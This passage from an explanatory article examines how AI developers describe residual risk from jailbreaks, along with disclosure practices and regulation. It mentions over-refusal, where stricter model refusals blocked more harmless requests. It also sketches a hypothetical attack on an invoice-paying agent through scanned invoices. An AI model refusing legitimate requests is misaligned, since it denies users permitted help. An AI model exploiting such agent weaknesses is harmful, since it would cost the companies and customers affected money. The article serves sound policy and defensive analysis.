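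A new product can also make a statement of residual risk out of date. OpenAI published the Astra system card in September 2026 and added a section that same month on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Such agents may read much more untrusted text than a chatbot does, so an attack success rate for the original products might not be a good guide to the risk from dots. OpenAI's summary of Astra's safeguards includes no date or event after which its conclusion would no longer apply.

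A safety case should also say when its evidence was collected. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited a trial that measured how much the older Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and did not repeat it with the new model. Anthropic did run cheaper automated tests on the new model and gave it the stronger of its two sets of protections anyway, so the trial's age may not have mattered much. But an old trial would be a poor justification for weaker defenses.

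People publish jailbreaks all the time, and most of them work badly. If any published jailbreak ended the claim, the claim would almost never be valid. The invoice company's claim ends when an attack succeeds more often than the company's stated upper bound. An attack that works on 10% of test invoices is within that bound, while one that works on 40% contradicts the claim.

The company also has to decide in advance what it will do next. Clymer and colleagues give their developer a month to fix the defenses or restrict access, but a payment agent can lose a lot of money in a month. Asking a person to approve new accounts is slower for customers, but it lets the agent keep working while the company investigates.

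### How developers describe what remains

Anthropic describes the remaining risk in words. In February it rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating covers both the risk its models add to that from other companies' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Assessing the second risk helps stop companies from using one another to excuse weak defenses.

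When a safety case calls a risk "very low", a reader can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in ten million. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported. Outsiders learned the direction of the change but not its size. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that cyberattacks have no chapter or formal rating in the report, although they account for more of its changes than any other subject.

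Anthropic plans to replace its risk reports every three to six months, which works roughly like an expiry date. But the August report covered events only up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought that a one-month gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

OpenAI is more specific about the cyber harms it wants to prevent. Its scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It also concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. But it concludes only that the safeguards are sufficient for launch, and does not estimate the harm that remains.

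Google DeepMind offers outsiders less help with reporting attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, report that it excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability disclosure program and that Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. They tried the tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no guarantee of a reply. A company that collects reports this way would struggle to compile a complete list of attacks that work on its models.

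Two sets of recommendations would bring these documents closer to the longer statement. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, and lists them, including those that keep the others effective over time. It gathers evidence, preferably with outside help, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI recommends asking third parties to criticize this justification and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

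GovAI groups its seven recommendations about biological misuse under four principles. The first is to make results comparable across companies by having developers use shared benchmarks and report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. The second is to report on each major deployment separately. The third is to specify how safeguards will become stricter as the model gives more uplift, and how developers will respond to new findings. The fourth is to preserve legitimate research through supervised access for vetted scientists.

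GovAI also wants developers to publish how often they block harmless requests. The statement about the invoice agent omits this rate. If the filter held up a tenth of genuine invoices, customers would soon switch it off, and the other figures would no longer apply to them. OpenAI reports that in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so some of the gain in safety came from stricter refusals that also blocked more harmless requests.

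### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a statement like this. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks, and the public gets at most a summary. Signatories must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, what the safety margin is, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if something seriously undermines it, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

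California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours.

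None of these rules requires a developer to publish how attack success rises with the number of attempts, or how many known jailbreaks still work. A company could follow all of them and publish little more about the remaining risk than that it is low.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

A thief could learn from the longer statement to send scanned invoices, and to send them early in the week, so developers can reasonably object to publishing this much detail.

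However, the items differ in how much they help attackers. The payment limit works just as well when attackers know about it, and the $100,000 estimate assumes that they take everything they can. But the risk from the weakness in scanned invoices rises if more people know about it before March 15. The company could therefore publish that two attacks remain unfixed and when it expects to fix them, tell affected customers privately which invoices to check, and show the attacks themselves only to an auditor. If publishing another figure, such as the response time, would greatly increase the expected loss, the original estimate depended on keeping that figure secret, and the company should have listed this as an assumption.

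Developers already publish summaries or redacted versions of internal reports. OpenAI calls the safeguards section of the Astra card a public summary of an internal report that its leadership relied on when approving the launch. The internal report contains details that could help attackers. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second reason is harder for outsiders to accept, because the company decides how much the public would benefit. SB 53 at least requires developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

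How far readers can trust a restricted version depends on who sees the rest. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used non-public material from Anthropic to review one section of the February risk report, about the risk of AI automating research. It concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The section was not about jailbreaks, but the review shows that outsiders can examine confidential evidence and publish their disagreement without publishing the evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external reviews of this kind, but they don't always happen. According to thezvi, the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested one for the August report but had not.

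Secrecy can also keep useful information from the people who need it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic make participants in their biological bounty programs sign agreements that restrict disclosure indefinitely, and that Anthropic's restrictions apply even after a fix. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may be barred from warning that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has a stake in the rules as well as experience with them.

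Their alternative comes from ordinary software security. Since 1988, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of vulnerabilities, worked with the affected companies and published advisories after they fix the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for AI that would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and keep the jailbreak confidential for a limited time. Google has argued that disclosure programs are a poor fit for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. If that is right, a short embargo could end while the attack still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, and they would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential in any case.

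The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on each model, including how many jailbreaks people had reported, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. An attacker could do little with these figures. A safety case could compare a developer's promise to fix jailbreaks within a month with its past repair times.
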